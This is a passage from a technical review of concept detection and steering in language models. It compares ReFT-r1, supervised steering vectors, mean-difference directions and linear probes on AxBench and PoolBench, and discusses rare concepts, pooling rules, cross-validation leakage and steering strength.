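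The paper's appendix plots the mean ROC curve for each method at each site, and the curve for each concept. It doesn't list true-positive rates at fixed false-positive rates, so it is hard to judge from the plots how well a method would find a rare concept. The F1 results are more informative about that.

### Detecting rare concepts

The first number in each cell below is the F1 that Wu and colleagues report on the balanced test set. The second is F1 with the 3,600 extra negatives included, so that about 1% of the examples are positive.

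| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.934 / 0.739 | 0.947 / 0.764 | 0.939 / 0.789 | 0.885 / 0.639 | 0.926 / 0.733 |
| SSV | 0.899 / 0.596 | 0.922 / 0.687 | 0.872 / 0.529 | 0.825 / 0.221 | 0.880 / 0.508 |
| Mean difference | 0.918 / 0.711 | 0.926 / 0.789 | 0.921 / 0.750 | 0.901 / 0.731 | 0.917 / 0.745 |
| Linear probe | 0.908 / 0.675 | 0.915 / 0.689 | 0.908 / 0.728 | 0.906 / 0.676 | 0.909 / 0.692 |

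Flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.67 on the balanced set and 0.02 when 1% of texts are positive, so the second number in each cell is the better measure of the detector. Both numbers are somewhat inflated because Wu and colleagues chose the thresholds that maximised F1.

At 1% positives, ReFT-r1 beats the probe by 0.061 to 0.075 at three sites, and by 0.041 on average over all four. ReFT-r1 compares better with the probe here than it does on AUROC. But difference-in-means, the simplest classification objective, has the highest average of the four methods, and it beats ReFT-r1 at layer 20 of the 2B model despite a lower AUROC there. In the abstract of the paper's published version, Wu and colleagues name difference-in-means as an example of the methods that detect concepts best.

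The SSV does much worse on rare concepts than its AUROC suggests. At layer 31, it trails the mean difference by 0.067 in AUROC but by 0.51 in F1 (0.22 versus 0.73). A detector would get an F1 of 0.22 if, for example, it found 18 of the 36 positives and also flagged 109 negatives. It would get 0.73 if it found 27 positives and flagged 11 negatives.

A plausible explanation is that the SSV was trained without negative texts, so nothing in its training lowered the scores of unrelated text. Among 3,600 extra negatives, a few are likely to score high by chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the methods doesn't change substantially when positives are rare. This is broadly right, but at layer 31 the SSV drops from well above the ordinary SAE to below it.

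The test also gets easier in one respect, because hard negatives probably make up a much smaller share of it. They have to be written for each concept, so the extra negatives are probably ordinary texts. A high F1 here mostly shows that a detector doesn't fire on unrelated text.

### What goes wrong at layer 31?

From layer 20 to layer 31 of the 9B model, AUROC fell by 0.097 for ReFT-r1, 0.056 for the SSV and 0.034 for the mean difference, but rose by 0.009 for the probe. Wu and colleagues don't explain this, so the following explanations are hypotheses.

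Each site has its own sample of concepts, but the samples for layers 20 and 31 seem about equally hard. Two of the benchmark's methods read only the text, not the activations, and each scored about the same on both samples. A language model asked to rate how strongly the concept is present had an AUROC of 0.940 on the layer 20 concepts and 0.943 on the layer 31 concepts. A classifier based on word counts had AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.912.

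Depth is another possible explanation, but only in combination with something specific to the 9B model. Activations close to the output may hold more information about the next token than about what the text has already mentioned, which would make predicting a concept more different from recognising it. But layer 20 of the 2B model is at about the same relative depth as the 9B layer, with fewer layers after it, and both next-token methods did better there than at layer 10.

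Training may also have failed completely for some concepts. Suppose that a share f of the ReFT-r1 detectors at layer 31 were no better than chance, and that the rest were as good as those at layer 20. Then

0.966 − f × (0.966 − 0.5) = 0.869,

which gives f ≈ 21%. The same calculation gives 20% from the balanced F1 scores and 20% from the F1 scores at 1% positives. If all the detectors had instead become equally worse, with Gaussian scores and an AUROC of 0.869, F1 at 1% positives would be only about 0.2. The actual figure is 0.639. So it looks as though roughly a fifth of the ReFT-r1 detectors failed and most of the others were fine.

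For the SSV, the three calculations give 14%, 23% and 61%, so this explanation doesn't fit. Its decline was probably spread across more concepts, with a smaller drop in each, and may have a different cause.

ReFT-r1 can fail completely because, as Rumbelow notes, activations in the residual stream share a large common offset from the origin. If training turns w far enough away from this offset, every token in every training text gets a negative score. ReLU sets these scores to zero, so the push is also zero. The writing term, the reading term and the penalty then contribute nothing to the gradient, and w stops changing. If all the test texts also score zero, AUROC is 0.5.

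The L1 penalty could make this more likely in later layers, where activations tend to have larger norms. Larger norms produce larger scores, which increase the penalty without a similar increase in the next-token loss. A value of λ that works at layer 20 might therefore be too large at layer 31.

The SSV can't get stuck like this, because its training doesn't use ReLU. But Wu and colleagues apply ReLU to its scores at test time, which could by itself hurt its results. If the highest token score is −5 in a positive text and −8 in a negative one, the order is correct, but after ReLU both texts score zero and count as a tie. The mean difference and the probe avoid this because they use the plain dot product. Counting the texts that score zero, and scoring them again without ReLU, would show how much of the decline ReLU explains, without training any new detectors.

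### Training on 6 to 144 examples

Wu and colleagues also trained ReFT-r1 on 6, 12, 24, 48, 72, 96, 120 and 144 texts per concept. They used ten concepts per site and averaged over three random seeds. Even with the smallest training set, which had three positive and three negative texts, average AUROC was roughly 0.8 or higher.

More data improved detection in the earlier layers. The trend was less clear in the 9B model, which might be another sign that its training was unreliable. Performance levelled off once there were enough examples, so Wu and colleagues conclude that training could cost even less. Generating 144 examples costs about $0.008 per concept.

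This test covers only ReFT-r1, so it can't show whether next-token loss needs fewer examples than a classification objective. It might, because a probe trained to classify six texts uses only their activations and labels, and many directions separate them perfectly. Next-token loss also draws on the model's later layers, which already respond to some directions much more than others. But the mean difference is fairly stable with little data, so it would be the most useful comparison.

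Ten concepts are also too few to reveal small effects. If AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.06 across concepts, the standard error of the average is about 0.02, the same size as most of the gaps between ReFT-r1 and the probe in the main experiment.

### Maximum or mean?

The AxBench paper contradicts itself about how token scores are combined into a text score. In the task description, Wu and colleagues define the text score as the maximum token score, but in the results section they write that they take the mean. The March 2025 revision still contains both statements.

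The maximum seems more likely. Wu and colleagues also mention it when explaining how they select SAE latents and score the attribution methods. Rumbelow, who followed the benchmark's evaluation procedure, uses the maximum too. Wu and colleagues don't mention a pooling rule in the instructions for their public code.

How to interpret ReFT-r1's lead depends on whether Wu and colleagues pooled token scores by maximum or mean. During training, ReFT-r1 averages the k highest token scores and penalises the rest, which suits it to a test that uses the maximum. The mean difference is computed from averages over all tokens, so mean pooling suits it better. Some of ReFT-r1's lead may therefore reflect a match between training and test if they used the maximum, but the lead is more impressive if they used the mean. Applying both rules to the same token scores would show how much the lead depends on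 this choice.

### Does the comparison isolate the loss?

It doesn't, because the four methods differ in too many other respects:

| | Mean difference | Linear probe | SSV | ReFT-r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | none | cross-entropy | next-token | next-token |
| Use of labels | to form two averages | a label for every token, copied from its text | to select the positive texts | none in the loss |
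| Score used in training | none | each token's score | none | mean of the top k scores after ReLU |
| L1 penalty on other tokens | no | no | no | yes |
| ReLU at test time | no | no | yes | yes |

Something other than the loss could explain all of ReFT-r1's lead over the probe at the first three sites. ReFT-r1 and the SSV both use next-token loss, yet ReFT-r1 beats the SSV at every site, by between 0.015 and 0.056. Its lead over the probe at those three sites is no larger than that.

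The top-k rule is a good candidate explanation for ReFT-r1's advantage over the linear probe. ReFT-r1 can ignore irrelevant tokens in a positive text because only the k highest scores determine how strongly it steers the model, while the linear probe must treat those tokens as positive examples. In the formatting experiment by Bhalla and colleagues, token labels improved cross-entropy probes even though the loss stayed the same, so focusing on the right tokens can evidently help.

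To isolate the loss, a researcher could train a probe that shares everything with ReFT-r1 except next-token prediction. It would compute the same token scores aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w) and the same average s of the k highest scores. It would then turn s into a probability that the text contains the concept,

p = σ(c s + b),

where c and b are two extra numbers that training adjusts. They are necessary because w has a fixed length of 1 and s can't be negative. The loss would be

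−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p) + λ Σ aᵢ (over tokens outside the top k),

where y is the text's label. Both methods would use the same positive and negative texts, the same optimiser and the same amount of tuning.

At layer 20 of the 2B model, the linear probe scores 0.946 and ReFT-r1 scores 0.965. If the new top-k probe also reached about 0.965, the top-k rule and the penalty would explain ReFT-r1's whole lead. If it stayed at 0.946, they would explain none of it, and next-token loss would be the likely reason. A score in between would mean that both contribute.

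Two more variants of ReFT-r1 would help explain the result. Training it without negative texts would show how much it learns from them. ReFT-r1 also uses the same vector to compute the score and to push the activations, while a probe's vector only computes the score. Training ReFT-r1 with a separate vector for each job would show whether sharing one makes it a better or worse detector.

None of this would be expensive. New training data for 500 concepts would cost about $4, at $0.008 per concept, and Wu and colleagues have already released their data. A paired test over 500 concepts could probably detect a gap of 0.005.

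Still, no published study appears to have run this ablation, so whether next-token loss itself improves detection remains an open question. Bhalla and colleagues compared several classification losses but did not include next-token loss. The RePS experiments compared next-token loss with a preference loss for the same kind of vector, but they measured steering, not detection.

### Later results on the same benchmark

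Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning comes close to the linear probe on AxBench without training a direction for any concept. It divides activation space into regions using activations from ordinary text. It subtracts the common offset from each activation and rescales the result to length 1. The resulting vector joins the region whose first member is nearest, provided that member is close enough. Otherwise it starts a new region. The method stops when a whole batch of activations creates no new regions.

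Rumbelow uses the concept labels only afterwards. For each concept, she scores a text by the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and the average member of a region. She computes the AUROC of every region on the 144 training texts, keeps the best region, and tests it on 36 new positives and 36 new negatives. With 5,796 regions, the average AUROC at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B was 0.937, compared with 0.946 for both the linear probe and the mean difference, and 0.965 for ReFT-r1.

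That figure comes from the configuration that scored best of ten on the test texts, so it slightly overstates the method's performance. AUROC also fell from 0.937 to 0.832 when Rumbelow represented a region by its first member instead of its average.

Even a version with only 226 regions scored 0.889. There were more than twice as many concepts as regions, so many concepts must have shared a region. The detector can't distinguish between concepts that share a region, but AxBench doesn't require this because it tests each concept separately. The result suggests that many of these tests require little more than recognising a broad topic or genre.

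SAEs show a similar pattern. The latent whose description supplied the concept has an average AUROC of 0.695 across the four sites. When Wu and colleagues chose the latent with the highest AUROC on the training texts, the average rose to 0.917, so the low original score is largely due to poor matching between latents and descriptions. If selecting from a fixed set of directions works this well, AxBench may be too easy to show clear differences between training objectives.

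Rumbelow copied the older methods' scores from AxBench instead of rerunning the methods, so her paper is not a replication of ReFT-r1's lead at layer 20. The comparison with her own method is fair only if both papers used the same pooling rule. She also leaves out the SSV, which scored 0.950 at this site. Her method has another advantage unrelated to its choice of regions, because it uses cosine similarity, which, unlike the dot product, corrects for the length of each activation.

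For ReFT-r1 and the SSV, there seem to be no AxBench detection results on any models newer than Gemma-2, which Google released in 2024.

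## Does the answer differ between lexical and semantic concepts?

The existing evidence on this question is indirect, since no published study appears to compare detectors trained on next-token prediction with those trained on classification separately for lexical concepts, such as mentions of the word "bank", and semantic ones, such as financial risk.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) measures how the directions that probes find relate to the model's language-modelling loss during training. Memorised words could account for some of that relation, so the paper subtracts the value for a control task in which each word has a randomly chosen label. It does not compare detectors trained with different objectives, so it is closely related to the question but does not answer it.

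The training rules suggest two conflicting predictions. One is that the supervised steering vector (SSV) should trail the linear probe most on lexical concepts. Next-token loss rewards steering the model just before the concept's words appear, which should hurt detection more for a lexical concept than for a semantic one that runs through several sentences.

ReFT-r1 could show the opposite pattern. The linear probe is trained with the response's label copied to every token, so if a 100-token response contains "bank" three times, 97 of the token labels are wrong. ReFT-r1 can ignore most of those tokens because of its top-k rule. In a response about financial risk, perhaps 40 tokens carry some evidence, so the copied labels do less harm. ReFT-r1's lead over the probe would then be largest on lexical concepts, but because of the top-k rule, not next-token loss.

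### AxBench's concepts and the word-count baseline

AxBench has enough concepts to compare results by type, but Wu and colleagues report only averages over all of them. They say the SAE descriptions they used lean towards token-level concepts, so the averages reflect lexical concepts more than semantic ones.

ReFT-r1 could beat the probe on average and still do worse on semantic concepts. For example, if 80% of the concepts were lexical, and ReFT-r1 led the probe by 0.03 on those and trailed it by 0.04 on the rest, its average lead would be 0.8 × 0.03 − 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.016. Wu and colleagues found a similar average lead, 0.019, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B.

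Wu and colleagues also tested a bag-of-words classifier, which applies logistic regression to a text's word counts and doesn't use the language model's activations. Its average AUROC was 0.914, slightly above the SSV's 0.912 and only 0.024 below ReFT-r1's. The SSV averaged higher than the bag-of-words classifier on the 2B model's concepts (0.942 versus 0.920) but lower on the 9B model's (0.882 versus 0.908).

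So vocabulary alone is enough for most of the performance on this test. That doesn't make the concepts strictly lexical, because a classifier can add up clues like "loan", "default" and "exposure", which often appear in texts about financial risk, even though none of them is necessary. But a classifier trained on word counts can't generalise to words missing from the 144 training texts. If "lender" never appears there, the classifier can't learn that it resembles "bank", whereas the language model has learned this in pretraining.

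The bag-of-words baseline could also help sort concepts into lexical and semantic. A short description such as "References to debugging processes and tools" could fit either group, but a high baseline AUROC would show that wording is enough to detect the concept, at least in these texts. A study could then plot each method's lead over the baseline against the baseline's AUROC. The AUROC used for sorting should come from separate test texts, not the ones used to measure the lead. Otherwise, a concept on which the baseline scored well by chance would look lexical and also show a small lead for every other method.

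### Hard negatives

AxBench comes closest to separating meaning from wording in its hard negatives. To make them, GPT-4o-mini lists words and phrases related to the concept and keeps those with more than one meaning. It then picks a meaning that should not count as the concept and writes a new response that uses the word in that sense.

A word related to financial risk might be "exposure", which can also mean the light that reaches a camera's sensor. The hard negative could be advice on photographing a waterfall with a long exposure. A detector that responds to the word would score this text high, while a detector for financial risk should score it low.

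AUROC on the hard negatives alone would show which of these a detector is doing. Since AUROC is an average over pairs, the overall figure is a weighted average,

AUROC = (1 − q) · A_ordinary + q · A_hard,

where q is the share of negatives that are hard, and the two A's are the AUROCs against each kind. Suppose q is 1/4. A detector that relies on wording might score 0.99 against ordinary negatives and 0.69 against hard ones, which gives 0.915 overall. One that relies on meaning might score 0.92 and 0.90, which also gives 0.915. The overall AUROC can't tell them apart.

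For the same reason, the bag-of-words score of 0.914 doesn't determine how well word counts separate positives from hard negatives. If they separated the ordinary negatives perfectly, their AUROC against hard negatives would be 1 − 0.086/0.25, or about 0.66, if q were 1/4, and 0.83 if q were 1/2.

Wu and colleagues don't report AUROC on hard negatives alone, and no such figures seem to be available elsewhere. Their public code already trains the detectors and runs them on the test texts, so calculating it would mainly require changing the scoring step. The result for a single concept would be noisy, since the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.05 for 36 positives, 9 hard negatives and an AUROC of 0.9. An average over 150 semantic concepts would have a standard error of about 0.01 if the true AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.1.

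Even then, the hard negatives would test meaning imperfectly. The photography text shares the word "exposure" with financial writing, but it also contains "shutter", "lens" and "tripod". A bag-of-words classifier can reject it because the other financial words are missing, without distinguishing the two senses of "exposure".

The procedure can also mislabel examples of purely lexical concepts. If the concept is any mention of the word "bank", a text about a muddy river bank is a positive example. A detector that correctly flags it would lose points if the benchmark counted it as a hard negative. Someone would have to check these labels before comparing hard-negative scores across concept types.

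Hard negatives also test only for false positives. A detector for financial risk should recognise a description of depositors queuing outside a lender, even in text without the usual financial vocabulary. Testing this would require positives written without the concept's typical words, and Wu and colleagues describe no such set.

### Could the detectors be recognising the author?

In AxBench's training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive responses and Gemma all the negative ones, so a detector could get low training loss just by recognising which model wrote a response. This is an inference from the benchmark's design. Wu and colleagues do not report measuring how much their detectors rely on this difference.

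GPT-4o-mini wrote both the positives and the hard negatives, so a detector that recognised only GPT-4o-mini's writing would separate the positives from all the ordinary negatives but rank them no better than chance against the hard ones. If q is the fraction of negatives that are hard, its overall AUROC would be 1 − q/2. That is 0.875 when a quarter of the negatives are hard, which is above the SSV's 0.854 at layer 31 of the 9B model, and 0.75 when half are hard.

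Without hard negatives in the training set, training doesn't penalize a detector for using authorship. The labels directly reward the linear probe and the word-count detector for doing so, and next-token loss rewards the SSV for imitating GPT-4o-mini's style.

The stylistic clue to authorship would probably narrow the AUROC gap between lexical and semantic concepts. The same clue is available for all 500 concepts, and it helps a detector most when the concept is hard to detect. If semantic concepts are harder to detect, the clue would inflate their AUROCs more.

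An easy way to measure the problem is to run one concept's detector on the positives of an unrelated concept in the same genre, against that genre's ordinary negatives. If the detector responds only to its own concept, its AUROC should be near 0.5. A much higher value would mean that it responds to something the positives share, most likely authorship. Length is another possibility if GPT-4o-mini's responses are longer than Gemma's, since the maximum token score tends to grow with the number of tokens.

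### PoolBench: concept types and pooling rules

The benchmark *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) reports results by type of concept, but only for directions fitted to labels. It tests 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Most passages have 300 to 500 tokens, and most concepts have about 700 positive and 700 negative training passages. Each of 19 pooling rules combines a passage's token activations into one vector before scoring.

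Averaged over concepts and models, AUROC was 0.770 for the mean activation and 0.764 for the last token. Taking the highest value in each dimension gave 0.748. This differs from taking the highest token score because the values for different dimensions can come from different tokens. The first token gave 0.502, as expected, since it comes before everything else in the passage.

The differences between concepts were far larger. Agarwal sorts the concepts into five families and gives these averages for some of them:

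| Family | Above 0.90 | 0.70–0.90 | "Near chance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical, few marker words | – | frustration, numerical precision | hedging (0.405), legal formality (0.412) |
| Lexical, cues in many words | depression (0.954) | film-review sentiment, toxicity | – |
| Syntactic | – | conditionality | causation (0.389), contrast (0.408), negation density |
| Register | code documentation (0.948), bureaucratic style (0.945), academic tone | – | – |
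| Semantic | planning (0.959), narrative | deference | – |

Differences in how the negatives were made probably explain most of the pattern in the table, so it doesn't necessarily show that abstract meaning is easier to probe for than a handful of marker words. For seven concepts, the negative is the positive passage with the markers removed or replaced. Five of these are in the last column, and the other two are frustration and conditionality. For the other ten concepts, the negatives are different passages, often from different sources, and none of these concepts is in the last column.

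The narrative task, for example, contrasts stories written from prompts with Wikipedia articles, which differ in much more than narrative. The hedging task contrasts a passage with a copy that makes the same claims without "may" or "perhaps". The hedging task is harder regardless of whether the concept is lexical or semantic.

The scores in the last column are also too low to be due to chance, which means the detectors tend to rank these passages in the wrong order. With 700 passages in each class, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.015, so 0.389 is about seven standard errors below 0.5.

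Cross-validation may be the cause. Agarwal fits and scores each detector using five-fold cross-validation on the training passages, but doesn't mention keeping each passage and its rewrite in the same fold. If the split ignores the pairs, a held-out passage will have its near-copy in the training data with the opposite label about 80% of the time. A detector that has learned to treat the rewrite of a passage on fishing quotas as a negative will then give the held-out original a low score.

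The mean difference shows how this works. Let the rewrite of passage i have activation cᵢ, measured from the overall average, and let the original have cᵢ + d, where d is the shift due to the concept. When both are in the training data, cᵢ cancels in μ₁ − μ₀. When the original is held out, its rewrite leaves −cᵢ/n in the direction, where n is the number of training passages per class. This lowers the original's score by roughly ‖cᵢ‖²/n. By the same argument, a held-out rewrite gains about as much. The expected gap between positives and negatives is therefore about

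‖d‖² − 2‖c‖²/n.

With n = 560, the gap is negative if c is more than about 17 times as long as d. A ratio that large seems plausible when d comes from changing a few connectives in a 400-token passage and averaging over all its tokens.

Two other results fit this explanation. On causation in Llama, a probe on the first token scored an AUROC of 0.499. That token carries no information about the passage, so the probe can't use it to identify near-copies. Agarwal's small neural network probes also scored lower than linear probes on all five concepts, by 0.008 to 0.18. Overfitting to random noise would normally pull AUROC towards 0.5, but memorising near-copies with the wrong label would push it down.

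The evidence doesn't establish Agarwal's conclusion that the activations themselves limit detection of these concepts. Repeating the cross-validation with each pair kept in one fold would be a simple check.

The same problem affects PoolBench's comparison of classification objectives. Averaged over all concepts and pooling rules, AUROC was 0.737 for the mean difference and 0.731 for logistic regression. Logistic regression did as well or better on easy concepts and worse on hard ones. The hard concepts are the ones with scores below 0.5, so this pattern may not be an effect of concept type. Near-copies would probably hurt logistic regression more, because it can fit individual training passages more closely than an average can.

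### Does pooling matter more for some concepts?

Agarwal's results for Llama-3.1-8B show how the pooling rule affected individual concepts:

| Concept | Mean | Last four tokens | Maximum per dimension | Mean of four chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic tone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.884 | 1.000 |
| Bureaucratic style | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| Code documentation | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
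| Deference | 0.889 | 0.839 | 0.872 | 0.886 |
| Conditionality | 0.416 | 0.748 | 0.465 | 0.492 |
| Causation | 0.408 | 0.404 | 0.447 | 0.433 |

Style is so easy to detect in these texts that four tokens are enough. For deference, the only semantic concept here, probes do a little better with the mean over the whole text than with the last four tokens, which is consistent with the evidence for deference being spread through the text. But the deference passages have only 8 to 128 tokens, so these results aren't directly comparable with those for the other concepts.

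Conditionality's AUROC depends most on the pooling rule. It is 0.416 with the mean and 0.748 with the last four tokens, possibly because averaging over all tokens makes the two near-identical passages more alike. Agarwal reports an average AUROC between 0.70 and 0.90 for conditionality across the three models. Llama averages 0.497 over all pooling rules, so the other two models would have to average at least 0.80 for the three-model average to reach 0.70.

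The rule in the last column had the highest overall AUROC in PoolBench, at 0.780, but this result is hard to interpret. The rule divides the passage into four equal chunks, averages each one, and then averages the four results. With equal chunks, this is the same as averaging all the tokens, and in a passage of several hundred tokens, small differences in chunk length barely matter. Yet the rule's score on conditionality differs by 0.076 from the score for averaging all the tokens. Either the code doesn't match the definition, or these scores are sensitive to tiny changes in the vectors.

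### Where in the network are words and meanings readable?

Choosing a layer might favour one type of concept over another. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models do not neatly fit the common view that early layers hold information about words and later layers hold information about meaning.

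The first test uses sets of three sentences, such as "The bank refused the loan", "The lender turned down the application" and "The bank refused the parcel". The first two mean roughly the same, while the first and third share more words. A layer passes if it places the first two closer to each other than either is to the third. With random distances, it would pass a third of the time.

This is a stricter test of meaning than AxBench's hard negatives, because the misleading sentence shares most of its words with the original instead of just one. Later layers generally did better, but shared words caused errors throughout the network. On the harder of the two datasets, which changes objects, attributes or relations in a description, failures remained common even in the upper layers.

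Rizwan and colleagues suggest that next-token pretraining encourages models to rely on surface cues. Their suggestion is about the loss used to train the model, so it doesn't show that a probe trained with next-token loss would rely on surface cues more than a classifier would. The embedding models also had trouble when only an attribute or a relation changed, even though their training explicitly rewards placing texts with similar meanings close together.

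The second test measures how well a linear map can recover the identity of each token from its activation. Recovery was very accurate in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network. It partly improved later, then declined again near the output.

To test how well each layer captured meaning, Rizwan and colleagues turned its activations into sentence vectors and ran them through a standard collection of embedding tasks. Performance on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also dipped at roughly 40–60% of the network's depth, and usually peaked in the last few layers. Clustering performance mostly rose with depth, and reranking performance hardly changed. So the middle layers' weaker results on wording were not offset by a matching improvement on meaning.

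Lexical concepts can remain easy to detect even when token recovery drops, because recovering a token means choosing among the whole vocabulary, while detecting a concept is a yes-or-no decision. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process code, trained logistic regression probes for 24 programming constructs that have their own keywords. Accuracy was between 97.6% and 99.7% at all 28 layers of a Qwen model, which also leaves little room for a different training objective to do better.

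The AxBench results show no clear effect of the middle layers. AxBench tested four sites, at about 38% and 77% of the depth of the 2B model and 48% and 74% of the depth of the 9B model. If Gemma 2 resembles Gemma 3, the 48% site (layer 20 of the 9B model) is in the region where both lexical and semantic information weaken. Yet ReFT-r1 and the mean difference had their highest AUROCs there, while the linear probe had its lowest. Each site also has its own sample of concepts, so a better test would train every method on the same lexical and semantic concepts at several depths.

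## Does the direction that detects a concept best also steer the model best?

The direction that detects a concept best is usually not the one that steers the model best. On AxBench, ReFT-r1, the mean difference and the linear probe detect concepts about equally well on average, but ReFT-r1's steering score is more than twice that of the mean difference and more than five times that of the probe. The supervised steering vector (SSV) steers worst of all, although it is trained only for steering. Training a direction through the model can evidently make it much better for steering, but next-token loss doesn't guarantee this.

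### The AxBench steering test

For each concept, Wu and colleagues give the model ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary user requests. They add the direction to the model's activations while it writes up to 128 tokens. GPT-4o-mini then rates the response from 0 to 2 on three questions: how well it incorporates the concept, whether it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

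3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0. A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A fluent answer that never mentions the concept scores 0, and so does a string of concept words that ignores the instruction.

The push is α w, where

α = steering factor × highest detection score,

and the highest detection score comes from the texts used to test detection. Wu and colleagues try 14 factors for each concept, choose the best one on five of the instructions, and report the score on the other five.

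| Method | Average steering score | Average AUROC | Steering: 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | – | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent, chosen by description | 0.165 | 0.695 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
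| SAE latent, chosen on labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| SSV | 0.026 | 0.912 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

A typical successful response, rated 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, scores 1.2. If every success scored 1.2 and every failure 0, these averages would mean that ReFT-r1 succeeds on about 45% of responses, the mean difference on 20%, the probe on 8% and the SSV on 2%. Asking the model to include the concept works better than steering with any single direction.

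The two SAE rows show most directly that better detection needn't improve steering. Choosing the latent on labelled texts gave a much better detector, but the steering score fell slightly. An SAE latent has one vector for reading and another for writing. Choosing by label favoured latents that read the concept well, but their writing vectors were no better than before.

ReFT-r1 steers better than the other directions at every site, including layer 31 of the 9B model, where it was the worst detector of the three leading methods. If about a fifth of its detectors there score zero on every text, as the detection results suggest, the scaling rule sets the steering strength for those concepts to zero. That could explain part of ReFT-r1's fall from 0.630 to 0.401, but the mean difference's score also halved between the same two layers.

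The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also wrote the positive training texts, so it might favour responses that resemble its own writing. This can't explain much of the ranking, since the SSV was trained on the same texts and came last. In one of the paper's sample outputs, strong ReFT-r1 steering towards "positive sentiments" makes the model write about sunshine and laughter when the instruction was to explain natural selection. The printed ratings are 0 for the concept and 2 for the instruction, the opposite of what one would expect. They are identical to the previous example's ratings, so this may be a copying mistake.

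Earlier work on grammar had already found an advantage for directions trained through interventions. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared methods by how well they could change the next-word predictions of the Pythia models. One method, distributed alignment search, takes the activations of two sentences, such as one with the subject "the author" and one with "the authors", and replaces the first activation's score along a direction w with the second's. Training adjusts w so that the model continues the first sentence as it would the second, for example with "are" instead of "is". This method changed the predictions more effectively than linear probes and the other alternatives. It was trained to do so, whereas a probe is trained only to tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

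### Why did the supervised steering vector fail?

Next-token loss by itself can't be the problem. LoReFT, which uses small trained matrices to edit activations at four layers, also trains only on next-token loss and only on the positive texts, and it scored 0.741. It didn't train for much longer either. On the 2B model, the chosen settings amount to about 48 updates for LoReFT and 36 for the SSV. But LoReFT can change activations in far more ways than a single vector can, and Wu and colleagues test it exactly as they trained it, without choosing a steering factor.

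The SSV shifts the activations by a different amount in testing than in training. In training, the shift is w itself, whose length is learned. Wu and colleagues fixed the length of the other directions at 1 but exempted the SSV because it was hard to steer with at that length. As a result, the SSV's length enters the scaling rule twice in testing.

To see this, let ℓ be the length of the SSV and M the highest dot product of any activation in the detection texts with a vector of length 1 in the same direction. The highest detection score is ℓM. With a steering factor f, the push therefore has length

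f × ℓM × ℓ = f ℓ² M,

which is f ℓ M times the length it had in training. Suppose ℓ is 5 and M is 20. A factor of 0.2, which one of the sample outputs uses, gives a push 20 times as strong as in training. To reproduce the trained push, the factor would have to be 0.01.

The same rule suits ReFT-r1 well. In training, the size of its push is the average of the highest scores in the text, so multiplying w by the highest detection score gives a push near the top of the training range. In the natural selection example, a factor of 0.2 failed to introduce the concept, 1.0 combined it with the topic, and 1.2 overrode the instruction.

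Wu and colleagues also chose the SSV's training settings by its detection AUROC on ten concepts rather than by how well it steered. They chose ReFT-r1's settings with the same kind of search, so both methods share this handicap, but it probably matters more for the SSV because its loss has no detection term. Among learning rates that all lower the next-token loss, the search could have picked one that produces a vector that detects the concept well but steers too strongly or too weakly.

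An easy way to check how much the scaling matters is to add each trained SSV to the activations at its original length. If the score rose towards ReFT-r1's, the test's scaling would explain most of the failure. Even then, the result would suggest that training on next-token loss doesn't guarantee good steering. The loss only measures the effect of adding w at one size, on texts that someone else has written. Later layers are not linear, so adding a much larger vector can have quite different effects. When the model writes its own response, it also has to introduce the concept itself, without a finished text to continue.

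### Comparing directions at a fixed side effect

The scaling rule also complicates the comparison between the probe and the mean difference. Classification tends to favour directions along which activations vary little within each class. The highest score along such a direction is lower, so the same factor gives a smaller push. Trying 14 factors should partly compensate, but a steering score alone doesn't show whether a direction is better or was only applied at a better strength.

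Sadeghi and Becker avoid this problem by comparing directions at strengths that produce equally large side effects. They measure the side effect on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering. For each direction, they find the strength at which this average reaches a fixed value, between 0.001 and 0.003 nats depending on the model and concept. This is a small change, comparable to shifting the probabilities of two tokens from 0.5 each to 0.53 and 0.47, which gives a divergence of about 0.0018 nats.

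They also vary the direction gradually by changing the constant c in their version of the Fisher formula. A small c gives a discriminant, and a very large c gives the mean difference. They test 13 values of c from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension, as well as the mean difference itself.

The models are Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The truthfulness probe classifies answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, as true or false. The steering effect for truthfulness is the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. The sentiment probe classifies Yelp reviews. Its steering test gives the model the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measures how much steering shifts the model towards words like "great" over words like "terrible".

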